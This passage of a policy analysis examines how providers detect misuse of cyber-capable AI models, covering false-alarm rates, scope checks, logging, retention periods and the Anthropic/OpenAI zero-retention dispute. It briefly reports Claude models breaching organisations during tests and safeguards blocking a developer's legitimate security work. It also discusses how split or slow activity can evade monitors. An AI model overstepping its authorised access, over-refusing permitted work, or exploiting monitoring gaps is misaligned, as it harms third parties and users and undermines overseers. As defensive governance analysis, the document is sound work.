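Human reviewers can resolve some of that ambiguity. They can read the customer's application, ask the customer what the work was for, or request the contract for a test. They also notice context that automated systems handle badly, such as a training exercise that uses a fictional company. But reviewers see only the cases brought to their attention. By default, Anthropic allows its staff to read retained conversations from its most capable models only through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag.

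Under the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic began introducing in autumn 2026, automated systems analyse traffic and can alert the customer directly, without review by Anthropic's staff. The customer knows what work it assigned, but its security team is badly placed to review an alert about one of its own members. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer also has to staff the alert queue, and the workload depends heavily on how many alerts are false.

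### Why most alarms can be false

When misuse is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a programme has 10,000 accounts and 10 of them are misused. A detector that catches 90% of the misused accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be right.

If the provider puts every alarm through a second, independent check that keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 8 true alarms and 5 false ones remain, and precision rises to about 62%. The table gives these results and those for a programme with stricter vetting, where only one account is misused. All the inputs are invented.

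| Misused accounts among 10,000 | Checks | True alarms, on average | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | First only | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 10 | Both | 8.1 | About 5 | 62% |
| 1 | First only | 0.9 | About 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 | Both | 0.8 | About 5 | 14% |

In the lower half of the table, the detector still catches 90% of misused accounts, and the programme is safer because there are fewer of them. But a flagged account is now less likely to have been misused. If the provider suspended every account that the first check flagged, it would cut off more than 100 innocent users for each guilty one. Good vetting is therefore a reason to require more evidence before acting on an alarm.

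Adding the second check also raises the number of misused accounts that are missed, from 1 of the 10 to about 2. The calculation holds only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second classifier that uses the same prompt and responds to the same words would repeat many of the first one's false alarms. Evidence from another source, such as the account's location or a record of what the customer has authorised, is more useful.

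The assumed false-alarm rate of 1% is probably too low for vetted testers. A classifier might flag 1% of the public but, say, 20% of testers, because testers routinely ask about exploits. With 10 misused accounts among 10,000, the first check would raise about 2,000 false alarms and 9 true ones, a precision below 0.5%.

Published tests can hide this problem because researchers include far more attacks than a provider would meet. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), which is explicit about this gap, studies attackers who copy a model by collecting its answers through many accounts, none of which looks unusual by itself. In its tests, the attackers controlled between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each group. If its 50 attacker accounts were hidden among 100,000 ordinary ones, they would make up about 0.05% of the total.

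The same caution applies to Magnet. Isak and Dressman describe their test set as balanced. If that means half the scenarios were attacks, the published scores imply that Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. In the invented programme with 10 misused accounts, the test's detection and false-alarm rates would produce 7 or 8 true alarms and more than 350 false ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, would fall from about 95% in the test to about 2%.

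None of these studies measured detection among admitted users. Pramod and colleagues used synthetic records, Isak and Dressman drew their harmless examples largely from public ChatGPT conversations, and Campbell studied students. To fill this gap, a provider would have to report how many admitted users it flagged, how many of those it cleared, and how much misuse it later discovered by other means. These numbers would depend on the tier, since an exploit request is much more ordinary in Daybreak Red than in Daybreak Blue.

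### Defenders' complaints and the providers' replies

Axios reported in August 2026 that many defenders had met high refusal rates on the leading models. In November, the developer ./techtipsy described one such experience in *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). They had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for easy security improvements in a product they were responsible for. It found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work.

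The developer objected to applying for verification because applicants wait for days, have to show identity documents, give up any exemption from data retention, and may still be refused. The developer added that criminals can use models without safeguards. According to KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), the developer finished the analysis with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, and the post received more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News.

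This is one person's account, and KIberblick notes that the person does not name the Claude model involved. It still shows a drawback of false alarms, because the block prevented no harm and sent a legitimate user to a different model, where Anthropic could no longer monitor the work. The argument about criminals is strong for simple tasks that freely available models can do, but weaker for capabilities that only the restricted models have.

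Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has stated that its section on cyber misuse does not prohibit security research on systems the user owns or operates. But the classifier that blocks requests cannot easily establish who owns a system, so it can block users who are following the policy.

OpenAI has offered other ways to reduce the effect of a mistake. The June 2026 version of its *Cyber Safety* explained that automated monitors sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2 instead of refusing them. Users could see in their logs which model had answered and could report errors with a feedback command. OpenAI expected the monitors to affect only a very small portion of traffic but gave no figure.

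It also planned, in most cases, to check individual requests instead of the whole account. This helps honest users, because one misunderstood prompt would no longer affect the rest of their work. But detection would get worse if the provider also stopped looking at the account as a whole, since misuse split across several requests is hardest to catch one request at a time. A provider can avoid this by acting immediately only on the suspicious request, while still counting that request as evidence about the account.

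Daybreak members who are still blocked from clearly defensive work can send OpenAI's support team the error message and request ID. OpenAI advises them not to include secrets or exploit targets unless it asks for them.

### Checking scope instead of topic

Penetration testers separate permitted from forbidden work by agreeing with the client in writing, before a test, on which systems they may attack, when and by what methods. If the provider had this agreement in a form that software could read, a monitor could check whether an action fell within the agreed scope instead of relying on the topic.

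In the earlier invented example, a hospital has hired a tester to attack its booking site. The record lists the site and its test server, the dates 1 to 12 March, and the use of web exploits. It does not list the company that handles the hospital's payments.

| What the tester or their agent does | Likely result of a topic check | Result of a scope check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs an exploit against the booking site on 4 March | Alarm | Permitted |
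| Runs the same exploit against the payment company on 4 March | Alarm | Alarm: target not listed |
| Runs the same exploit against the booking site on 20 March | Alarm | Alarm: dates have passed |
| Sends phishing emails to hospital staff on 4 March | Alarm | Alarm: method not listed |

The topic check raises the same alarm four times, so the investigator learns little from it. The scope check clears the permitted work and attaches a specific reason to each of the other alarms. It would also suit supervising agents, because an agent's command to connect to a server usually contains an address, which software can compare with the list before the connection opens. This gives the monitor a definite point at which to intervene, which the session monitors in Pramod and colleagues' tests often failed to find.

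Daybreak already limits members to authorised systems, and its approvals for companies specify the organisation, users, project and models, according to OpenAI's onboarding guide. Adding each job's targets and dates would let a monitor check whether the work was authorised.

The method depends on the record being true, and a dishonest customer could list a victim's website as its own. For systems on the internet, the provider could ask for proof of control, such as a code that the customer places on the site. This would not work for internal networks, because many organisations use the same private addresses, and 10.0.0.5 at one company is a different machine from 10.0.0.5 at another. There, the provider would have to rely more on the customer's word or connect the record to a particular test environment.

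Some requests don't name a target. A tester may paste in code and ask for an exploit without saying where it will run. The monitor could ask which job the request is for, but a user willing to misuse the access may also lie. A false answer would still leave evidence that investigators could compare with the customer's records.

Honest testers also need some flexibility. Scopes change during a job, and a tester may discover a forgotten server that the client wants to add. If amending the scope takes three days, people will write very broad scopes at the start, and the record will be of little use for detecting misuse. Emergencies are harder, because a team responding to an attack may not know in the morning which machines it will need to examine by the afternoon. The provider could let a named manager at the customer approve additions immediately and review them later.

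The record is sensitive because it shows which systems a company is testing and when, which would be useful to an attacker. The provider could reduce this risk by running the comparison on the customer's own infrastructure and receiving only the result. It would then need some assurance that the customer had not altered the record after an alarm.

Research on widely used software may have no client or target system. A record could instead name the program, the version and an isolated machine on which the researcher will test it. An agent could then try exploits repeatedly on that machine without raising an alarm, unless it tried to connect to an outside address.

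## What should be logged, and how long should it be kept?

Monitors need logs to connect requests made in different weeks, and investigators need them when a victim reports a breach. An investigator has to establish who used the access, what they obtained and whether they had permission. The provider can answer these questions only if it was logging the relevant activity at the time and has kept the logs.

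### A log that could support an investigation

OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may include classifier results alongside the text of requests and answers. In a vetted-access programme, the log also has to show the user's access terms at the time, because a user may have permission to run an exploit one week and not the next. A log that could support an investigation would have the following fields.

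| Field | Question it answers | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Account, and the verified person behind it | Whose access was it? | Metadata |
| Credential, device and network address | Did the account holder send the request, or someone with a stolen key? | Metadata |
| Organisation and project | Did this part of the customer's business have approval? | Metadata |
| Exact model version | What could the model do that day? | Metadata |
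| Safeguard tier | Which refusals had the provider relaxed? | Metadata |
| Time, with time zone | In what order did things happen, and do the victim's records match? | Metadata |
| Prompt | What did the user ask for? | Content |
| Output | What did the user obtain? | Content |
| Tool calls and their results | What did the agent do, and to which system? | Mixed |
| Classifier results and classifier version | What did the provider know, and when? | Derived from content |
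| Authorised scope | Did the user have permission for this target, method and date? | Mixed |
| Changes to permissions | Who granted, widened or removed the access? | Metadata |

Logs need separate entries for the account and the person using it. An API key belongs to a project, and several people and programs may use it, so an investigator with a log that records only the key can identify the project but not which person or program used the key. The customer can fix this by giving each program its own key and recording who runs it.

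The log also has to preserve the scope and permissions that applied at the time of each action. Suppose the hospital's tester from the earlier example attacks the staff portal on 4 March, and the hospital adds the portal to the agreed scope on 10 March. An investigator who saw only the current scope would wrongly conclude that the tester had permission on 4 March.

Changes to settings also take time to apply. OpenAI tells Daybreak customers to allow about 15 minutes for a change to an API project and about 10 minutes for a change to a workspace. If an administrator switches Daybreak off at noon, a request at 12:05 could still receive the looser safeguards. The provider should therefore log both the settings change and the tier it applied to each request.

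OpenAI already asks for many of these details when an approved customer reports a fault, including the organisation, project, Daybreak level, model ID, saved settings, request ID and a timestamp with its time zone. If every log entry included the request ID, an investigator could link a prompt to its output, its classifier results and any tools the agent used.

### Content and metadata

Content is what the user and the model wrote, including code and files, while metadata describes a request without reproducing it. OpenAI applies this distinction when customers ask it to keep their data in one region. It stores their content there, but may process account data and usage statistics elsewhere.

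Some fields are hard to classify. An agent's command to connect to a server contains an address, which may identify the client under test. A classifier label such as "malware analysis, high severity" summarises a conversation without quoting it. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, the company makes "anonymized shingles" from prompts and responses to one of its cybersecurity models. Shingles are short overlapping pieces of text that software can compare to find near-copies. How much they reveal depends on how the provider anonymises them.

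Storing content and metadata separately lets the provider delete the content sooner. It also lets an investigator start with metadata, such as sign-ins and request volumes, and read the content only if the metadata looks wrong.

### Tamper evidence, legal holds and deletion

A log is weak evidence if someone under suspicion could have edited it. That includes the provider, which may have admitted the wrong applicant or ignored an alarm. One common protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from data, and changing the data changes the code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry creates a mismatch with the hash stored in the next one. Someone could hide the change by recomputing all the later hashes, unless an outsider, such as the customer or an auditor, already holds a copy of one of them.

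A provider can delete a prompt without breaking the log's hash chain if the log entry holds only the prompt's hash and the prompt itself is stored separately. Someone could recover a short prompt by hashing guesses until one matched, so the provider should add a random value to the prompt before hashing it, and delete that value along with the prompt. The chain still shows that the entry existed and that nobody has changed it, without revealing the text.

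Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens retained data, and the reviewer cannot alter the log. The prompts and permission records need similar protection.

A hash chain cannot prove that a log entry was true when it was written. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use, and the threats he considered included operators who lie about which model they are running. He found that 15 were backed by commercial technology, but judged none adequate against an operator with the resources of a state. In a vetted-access programme, a cloud platform or customer that keeps its own log could likewise enter false data from the start.

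A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting particular records because an investigation or lawsuit may need them. With a 30-day log, the oldest day is deleted every night. If an analyst becomes suspicious on Friday and a lawyer approves the hold on Monday, the provider has lost three days of evidence. It would be better to let the analyst immediately freeze an account's records for a few days, and to require approval for anything longer. The hold should name the accounts and dates it covers and end when the case does, or it will turn into permanent retention.

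A deletion rule should list every store it covers, including backups, so that deletion reaches every copy. OpenAI distinguishes its abuse-monitoring logs from "application state", the data a feature stores in order to work. For its agents service, the log expires after 30 days, but the application state remains until the customer deletes it. On Amazon Bedrock, customers can set the service not to store a response, but AWS's *Data retention* states that Amazon may still keep the data from some models for safety review, where the customer cannot retrieve it.

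### The rules in late November 2026

Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect on 9 June 2026, when the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule now applies to six models, which Anthropic calls Covered Models: those two, the 5.1 versions of both, added on 31 August, and the 5.2 versions, added on 9 November. Anthropic keeps all prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless it needs them for a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) must give it up wherever its staff can access a Covered Model, but can keep it for older models elsewhere.

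As a temporary exception, eligible customers may use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications while Anthropic introduces a system that keeps the data in the customer's storage. Anthropic can withdraw this exception, including in response to misuse. The exception names only the Fable models, so Mythos customers remain under the general rule.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Customers can apply for Zero Data Retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both keep nearly all customer content out of these logs, but Modified Abuse Monitoring lets other features store data. For Daybreak projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with ZDR, OpenAI generally also requires Private Safety Processing, a system that monitors related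 requests together using storage the customer controls.

OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring from a specific customer for specific models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent what it calls severe risk activity. It can then keep content that its classifiers flag. It must first notify the customer in writing, which is fair if the customer is innocent but could also alert someone who is misusing the models. OpenAI also cannot recover content it has already discarded.

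The rules change again when a customer reaches the model through a cloud platform.

| Service | What the company keeps | For how long | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Covered Models | All prompts and outputs | At least 30 days | Investigations; legal duties; temporary ZDR for some Fable customers |
| OpenAI, API | Abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | Legal duties; protection from harm; ZDR; Modified Abuse Monitoring |
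| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts that need investigation after an automated flag | Up to 90 days | Customers with a Master Agreement |
| Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | None stated for logging |
| Google Cloud, advanced Anthropic and OpenAI models | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | ZDR with the model provider's approval |
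| Amazon Bedrock, Fable models | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | ZDR for eligible customers |
| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic only | Up to 30 days | ZDR on request |
| Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI models | A sample of prompts and outputs after signs of abuse | No period stated | Modified abuse monitoring |

Before Fable 5, AWS did not store prompts or outputs for abuse detection. At the June launch, AWS required Fable customers to let it share their data with Anthropic, but it now keeps the data within its own systems. The European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives 31 December 2026 as the end of temporary zero data retention for eligible Fable customers.

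Microsoft describes its process without giving a retention period. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a Microsoft employee answering a customer's question gave a figure of up to 30 days (Singh, 2025), but that answer dates from February 2025.

Most of these figures are 30 days, but some are maximums and others are minimums. A provider that keeps text for "up to 30 days" promises customers that it will be gone by then, and may delete it sooner. An investigator can rely on finding the text on day 29 only if the provider commits to keeping it for "at least 30 days".

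The evidence also depends on how a customer bought the model. Google keeps all traffic to OpenAI's Astra and Sol models, while Amazon keeps only what a classifier has flagged. OpenAI offers Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock, so if an approved tester misuses it there without setting off a classifier, Amazon may have no text to examine. Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program who use Bedrock may leave no text either, because they are exempt from data retention.

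### Is 30 days long enough?

The answer depends on detection lag, the time between the first event of a breach and its discovery. A simple model assumes that an undiscovered breach has the same chance of coming to light on any given day. The lag then follows an exponential distribution. If its median is m days, half of all breaches are still undiscovered after m days, a quarter after 2m, and so on. The first event is still in the log if someone discovers the breach within the retention period of R days. The share of breaches for which this is true is:

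share = 1 − 2^(−R/m)

If the median lag is 30 days, a 30-day log still contains the first event in 50% of cases, a 90-day log in 87.5%, and a 180-day log in 98.4%. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has published a median lag for misuse by vetted users. The table shows how much they change with the median lag.

| Median lag | 30 days' retention | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
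| 11 days | 85% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 26 days | 55% | 91% | 99.2% |
| 30 days | 50% | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| 90 days | 21% | 50% | 75% |

The formula concerns only the first event, and records of later ones may survive. If an intruder copies a key on 1 March and the provider finds out on 20 April, a 30-day log reaches back only to 21 March. It shows the intruder's recent activity, but not how they got in or what they took first.

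The closest measurements come from ordinary computer intrusions, where "dwell time" is how long an intruder stays in a network before someone detects them. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the median dwell time in the cases it investigated in 2024 was 11 days, and 26 days when an outside party alerted the victim. The first two rows of the table use these figures.

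Median times to detect an intrusion may be too optimistic for vetted access, because ransomware attackers shorten the median by announcing themselves to demand payment. An approved tester who quietly attacks a competitor has no reason to reveal the attack, and the provider may not learn of it until the victim traces it to an AI model.

A median can also hide a long tail. If half of all breaches set off alarms and have a median detection lag of 3 days, while the other half are quiet and have a median lag of 180 days, the overall median is about 13 days. A 30-day log would then contain the first event in only 55% of cases, and a 180-day log in only 75%. The simple formula, applied to a median of 13 days, would give 80% and over 99.9%. A provider therefore needs to know the full distribution of its detection lags to choose a sensible retention period.

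Incidents involving AI agents in 2026 suggest that long detection lags do occur. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases of unauthorised access by Claude models, which happened during evaluations that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest case therefore took place about three to four months before the public learned of it. Anthropic must have discovered the incidents before announcing them, so the detection lag was shorter.

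These incidents happened in Anthropic's own tests and were not breaches by vetted users. The retention rules for customers do not limit what the company keeps about its own work. But if a customer's agent had done the same thing in April and nobody had flagged it, a 30-day log would no longer have contained the text by the end of May.

Anthropic chose a 30-day retention period partly to detect misuse. It hopes to catch best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. An attacker can do this in an afternoon, so 30 days is ample. Espionage campaigns may last much longer. Anthropic argues that it has to store data for "a meaningful period of time" to connect such activity, but does not explain in its announcement why it chose 30 days.

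### Export controls and the EU AI Act

The US Export Administration Regulations generally require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years after the export or the end of the transaction, whichever is later. If a government agency asks for a record, the company may not destroy it without the agency's written permission, even after the five years are up.

These records are mostly contracts, invoices and correspondence. They show who received the goods and on what terms, but seldom everything the buyer later did with the goods. The closest equivalents in a vetted-access programme are the application, the approval and the list of people with access. These take up little space and contain few client secrets, so keeping them for five years would be reasonable, but the same argument does not extend to prompts.

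Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include software for selecting job applicants, to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them to keep the operational logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*).

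The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). A cybersecurity model is also not automatically high-risk under the Act, since the classification depends largely on what the system is for. Six months is still a useful comparison because it is a legal minimum for logs of how people use an AI system, and is about six times as long as most of the periods above.

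Punzi and colleagues also note that anyone who builds on another company's model is responsible for the finished system's compliance, but may not have the technical information to demonstrate it. A log specification for vetted access should therefore state which party records each field. For example, only the customer can record the scope of the job, and only the provider can record which classifier ran.

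### The case for keeping less

Many organisations have promised their clients that outsiders will not hold the clients' information. Customers told Anthropic that when another company starts storing a bank's data, the bank may have to notify all its own customers and change contracts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that retention requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations.

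Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's June rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had negotiated, with no way to opt out. Anthropic has since offered the temporary exception for the Fable models. The company had predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

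Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a way to look for patterns of misuse without ending zero data retention, which sets it apart from its main competitor, Anthropic. OpenAI's commercial interest in this alternative does not invalidate the objections to retention or show that the alternative detects misuse as well as retention does.

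The log is also a target for thieves. If customers use the model at a steady rate, a 180-day log contains six times as much text to steal as a 30-day log. Some of the older text will have lost its value because the customer has repaired the flaws it describes, but passwords, network layouts and unrepaired flaws can stay useful to an attacker for years.

The benefit of longer retention also shrinks as the period grows. With a median lag of 30 days, extending retention from 30 to 90 days preserves the first event in another 37.5% of breaches. Extending it from 90 to 180 days adds only 11%, while doubling the amount of text at risk.

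The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also limits retention, allowing an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. A vetted programme's log holds the names of verified users and may include details about people in the files they analyse. The regulation does not set a number of days, so the provider has to justify the period it chooses. Measured detection lags would be a much better justification than a vague possibility that old prompts might be useful one day. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring the training of a model, and that the law in this area is underdeveloped.

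### Different periods for different records

Anthropic's general rules for business customers already set several retention periods. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes API prompts and outputs within 30 days. If a classifier flags a conversation as a violation of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

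Keeping only flagged conversations reduces the amount of innocent text in storage, but it preserves evidence of a breach only if a classifier notices the breach in time. Inconspicuous breaches are the most likely to be discovered late, after the provider has deleted the text. Keeping a random sample of unflagged conversations would partly address this, because the provider could recheck them with newer classifiers and estimate how many breaches it misses. In one of its services, OpenAI may similarly keep a sample of requests, as well as flagged content, for automated review.

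A vetted-access programme could combine these ideas as follows. The periods are suggestions based on the comparisons above.

| Record | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, outputs and full tool calls | 30 days | Detecting patterns and investigating recent breaches |
| Flagged content, or content under a legal hold | Until the case ends, up to two years unless the law requires longer | Investigations and appeals |
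| Small random sample of other content | 180 days | Estimating how much misuse the monitoring misses |
| Metadata, classifier results, addresses that agents contacted, and authorised scopes | 180 days | Tracing stolen accounts and answering late reports |
| Applications, approvals and changes to permissions | The period of access plus five years | Showing who had access and who approved it |

Providers might also vary the first row by tier. Misuse of Anthropic's Specialized Access could do great harm, for instance to a power grid, which is a reason to keep those users' text longer. But that text would be especially valuable to an attacker, so the provider would have to protect it better than an ordinary log.

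Suppose the company that handles the hospital's payments discovers on 1 July that someone broke into its systems on 4 March. Under this scheme, the provider deleted the prompts in early April. It can still see that an agent under the tester's account contacted the payment company's server on the afternoon of 4 March, and that the server was outside the agreed scope. The payment company's own records may show what the agent did there. But nobody can tell from the provider's log whether the tester told the agent to attack that server or the agent went there unprompted, because only the conversation would have shown this.

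## Who may read the logs?

To explain the break-in at the payment company, an investigator at the provider would need to read a conversation that might also contain the hospital's source code, patient records the agent came across, and unpatched flaws. The hospital has good reasons, and often legal duties, to keep people at an AI company from reading it.

Anthropic and OpenAI argued publicly over this conflict in the summer of 2026. Both have since moved towards a similar compromise, in which the customer can hold the stored text, software scans it, and the provider's staff receive only an alert. They still differ on who investigates, and the compromise works much better for some breaches than others.

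### Anthropic's reviewers

Only a small set of approved reviewers may use the controlled route to retained conversations from Anthropic's most capable models, and they cannot alter the log of each access. Anthropic gives an automated flag as an example of a valid reason to open a conversation, but does not list the other reasons on its help page about the rule.

A log of this kind deters a curious reviewer only if someone else reads it. Eligible organisations can add audit logs that show when the provider's staff opened their data. They can also manage their own encryption keys and can normally block further access by withdrawing them, but until then the provider's systems can still decrypt the data.

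Members of the Cyber Verification Program accept human review of safety flags by default, so Anthropic's reviewers are likely to see a good deal of penetration testers' work, including the exploits and unpatched vulnerabilities the testers most want to keep confidential.

People admitted as individuals have little choice about data retention with either company. Anthropic already kept conversations on its consumer plans before June, and Axios reported that OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) controls do not apply to its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Only eligible organisations can use the newer arrangements.

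### The 2026 dispute over zero data retention

Anthropic's business customers generally understood why the company wanted to keep their text, and accepted that a person who checks an alarm can confirm real misuse and clear up mistakes. But many in regulated industries objected to who would do the checking, according to Help Net Security. They told Anthropic that the reviewer had to be one of their own employees, because rules restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or reports on drug safety. Their own teams already had the training and clearance.

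Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks, worked with Anthropic to settle who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can access, and when a human may look at the data.

Healthcare companies have similar concerns. Zach Powers, the security chief of Abridge, said that protecting sensitive data was fundamental to earning the trust of clinicians and patients, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026). European companies may also struggle to approve storage by the provider under data protection law and the separate rules for health and financial records, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

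Anthropic replied that it needed the text to catch attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI agreed that attacks can be spread this way but claimed that it could find them without showing its staff the text. At a briefing on 19 August, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access and what security tools can detect in another.

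*The Wall Street Journal* interpreted OpenAI's announcement as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web. But the next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that the two companies had reached "the same conclusion - and the same solution". He described a system in which the customer owns the infrastructure and Anthropic supplies the automated monitoring, The Stack reported.

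Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thought the remaining disagreement was about how much raw text a provider needs in addition to its alerts. He thought Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. He also warned, in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), that zero retention shifts forensic work to the customer rather than eliminating it. He gave that warning in August, before Anthropic announced its own version, and it now applies to both companies.

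### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November. It works as follows.

1. The customer sets up storage in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys, the access policies and the audit log.
2. When someone uses the model, the service writes an encrypted safety record to that storage. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning. The service then deletes its own temporary copy.
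3. Automated systems scan a rolling window of these records for patterns, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of a stolen credential, or an agent that exceeds its user's intentions.
4. If they find one, they create a "Safety Case", which lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers.
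5. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic.

Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the text behind it, its safeguards lead Jon Turow told Bloomberg. Metz also reports, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that software run by the cloud service occasionally performs 15-minute scans. As of September, Anthropic had not published the length of the rolling window. Help Net Security noted that the length matters to anyone assessing what an attacker could hide by spreading activity over a longer period.

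Accounts of the fifth step differ. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts. Exame, describing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. Both could be true if the staff use the identifiers to find the same conversations in the customer's own application logs. A customer without such logs might then receive an alert it could not investigate.

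On Anthropic's own platform, the protection applies to requests made through the Messages API, the standard way for software to call the model. It does not automatically extend to data that other features store, including uploaded files, batch results and sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. A tester who uploads a client's source code as a file therefore cannot assume that the only stored copy is in the customer's account.

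### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and its other modes

OpenAI began deploying Private Safety Processing (PSP) in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). In the version for zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers, the text stays in storage that the customer controls. When the system identifies a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only a category and a severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to enforce its rules. The customer can investigate in its own systems and may send OpenAI the relevant text, for instance to appeal.

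Under EFS, Anthropic relies on the customer to say what happened, whereas OpenAI says it can make a decision under PSP based on the signal alone. The difference may be smaller in practice, since Anthropic also receives an alert and controls the service.

OpenAI has two further modes, which it can impose on a particular customer for particular models after giving written notice. Their names are similar, but they differ in an important way.

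- **Private Retention with PSP**, formerly called "Eyes Off", keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI excludes these logs from human review unless the law requires it.
- **Safety Retention** is OpenAI's name for the mode described earlier, which it may impose only over severe risk activity. Its staff can read the content that its classifiers flag.

OpenAI attaches no such condition to Private Retention. Customers with OpenAI's healthcare agreement may process patient data on eligible services under either mode. A hospital should therefore check which mode applies to it, because under Safety Retention an OpenAI employee could read a flagged conversation containing a patient's record.

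In its August preview, OpenAI wrote that customers would control the keys to content stored on its infrastructure and that its personnel would have no copy. But the exception for legally required review makes sense only if OpenAI can sometimes obtain readable text. It could ask the customer to unlock the data or have some other means of access. OpenAI does not specify which in its general data rules, so a customer should ask before relying on the encryption.

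The table compares the arrangements as of late November 2026. In all of them, the customer can also cancel its own API keys.

| Arrangement | Who stores content | Who holds the keys | Who may read flagged content | Who can act on an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default | Anthropic or the cloud platform | Provider; customer as an option | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, EFS | Customer | Customer | Customer's team, probably through its own logs | Customer; Anthropic also gets an alert |
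| OpenAI, default | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, which states no exclusion of human review | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | Customer | Customer | Customer; OpenAI only if the customer shares it | OpenAI, on category and severity; customer |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI | Customer, under the August design | No OpenAI staff unless the law requires it | OpenAI, on category and severity; customer |
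| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | Not stated | OpenAI staff | OpenAI |

Even under ZDR and Private Retention, OpenAI keeps an image for manual review if its scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material, because American law requires the company to report such material.

### One stolen key under each arrangement

Suppose an intruder copies an API key from an engineer at an approved security company. Over three days, in separate sessions, the intruder asks about weaknesses in a retailer's remote-access software, then asks for an exploit, then asks which security tools would detect it. Each request would be normal for the company's testers. Under plain zero data retention (ZDR), a classifier would assess each request separately and might pass all three.

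Under Anthropic's default, the monitoring could connect the sessions and flag them. An approved reviewer opens the text and sees the retailer's name but cannot tell whether the retailer has hired the company for a test, so Anthropic has to ask. By then its reviewer has read about the weaknesses of a business that may have no relationship with Anthropic. An investigation from OpenAI's default logs would be much the same.

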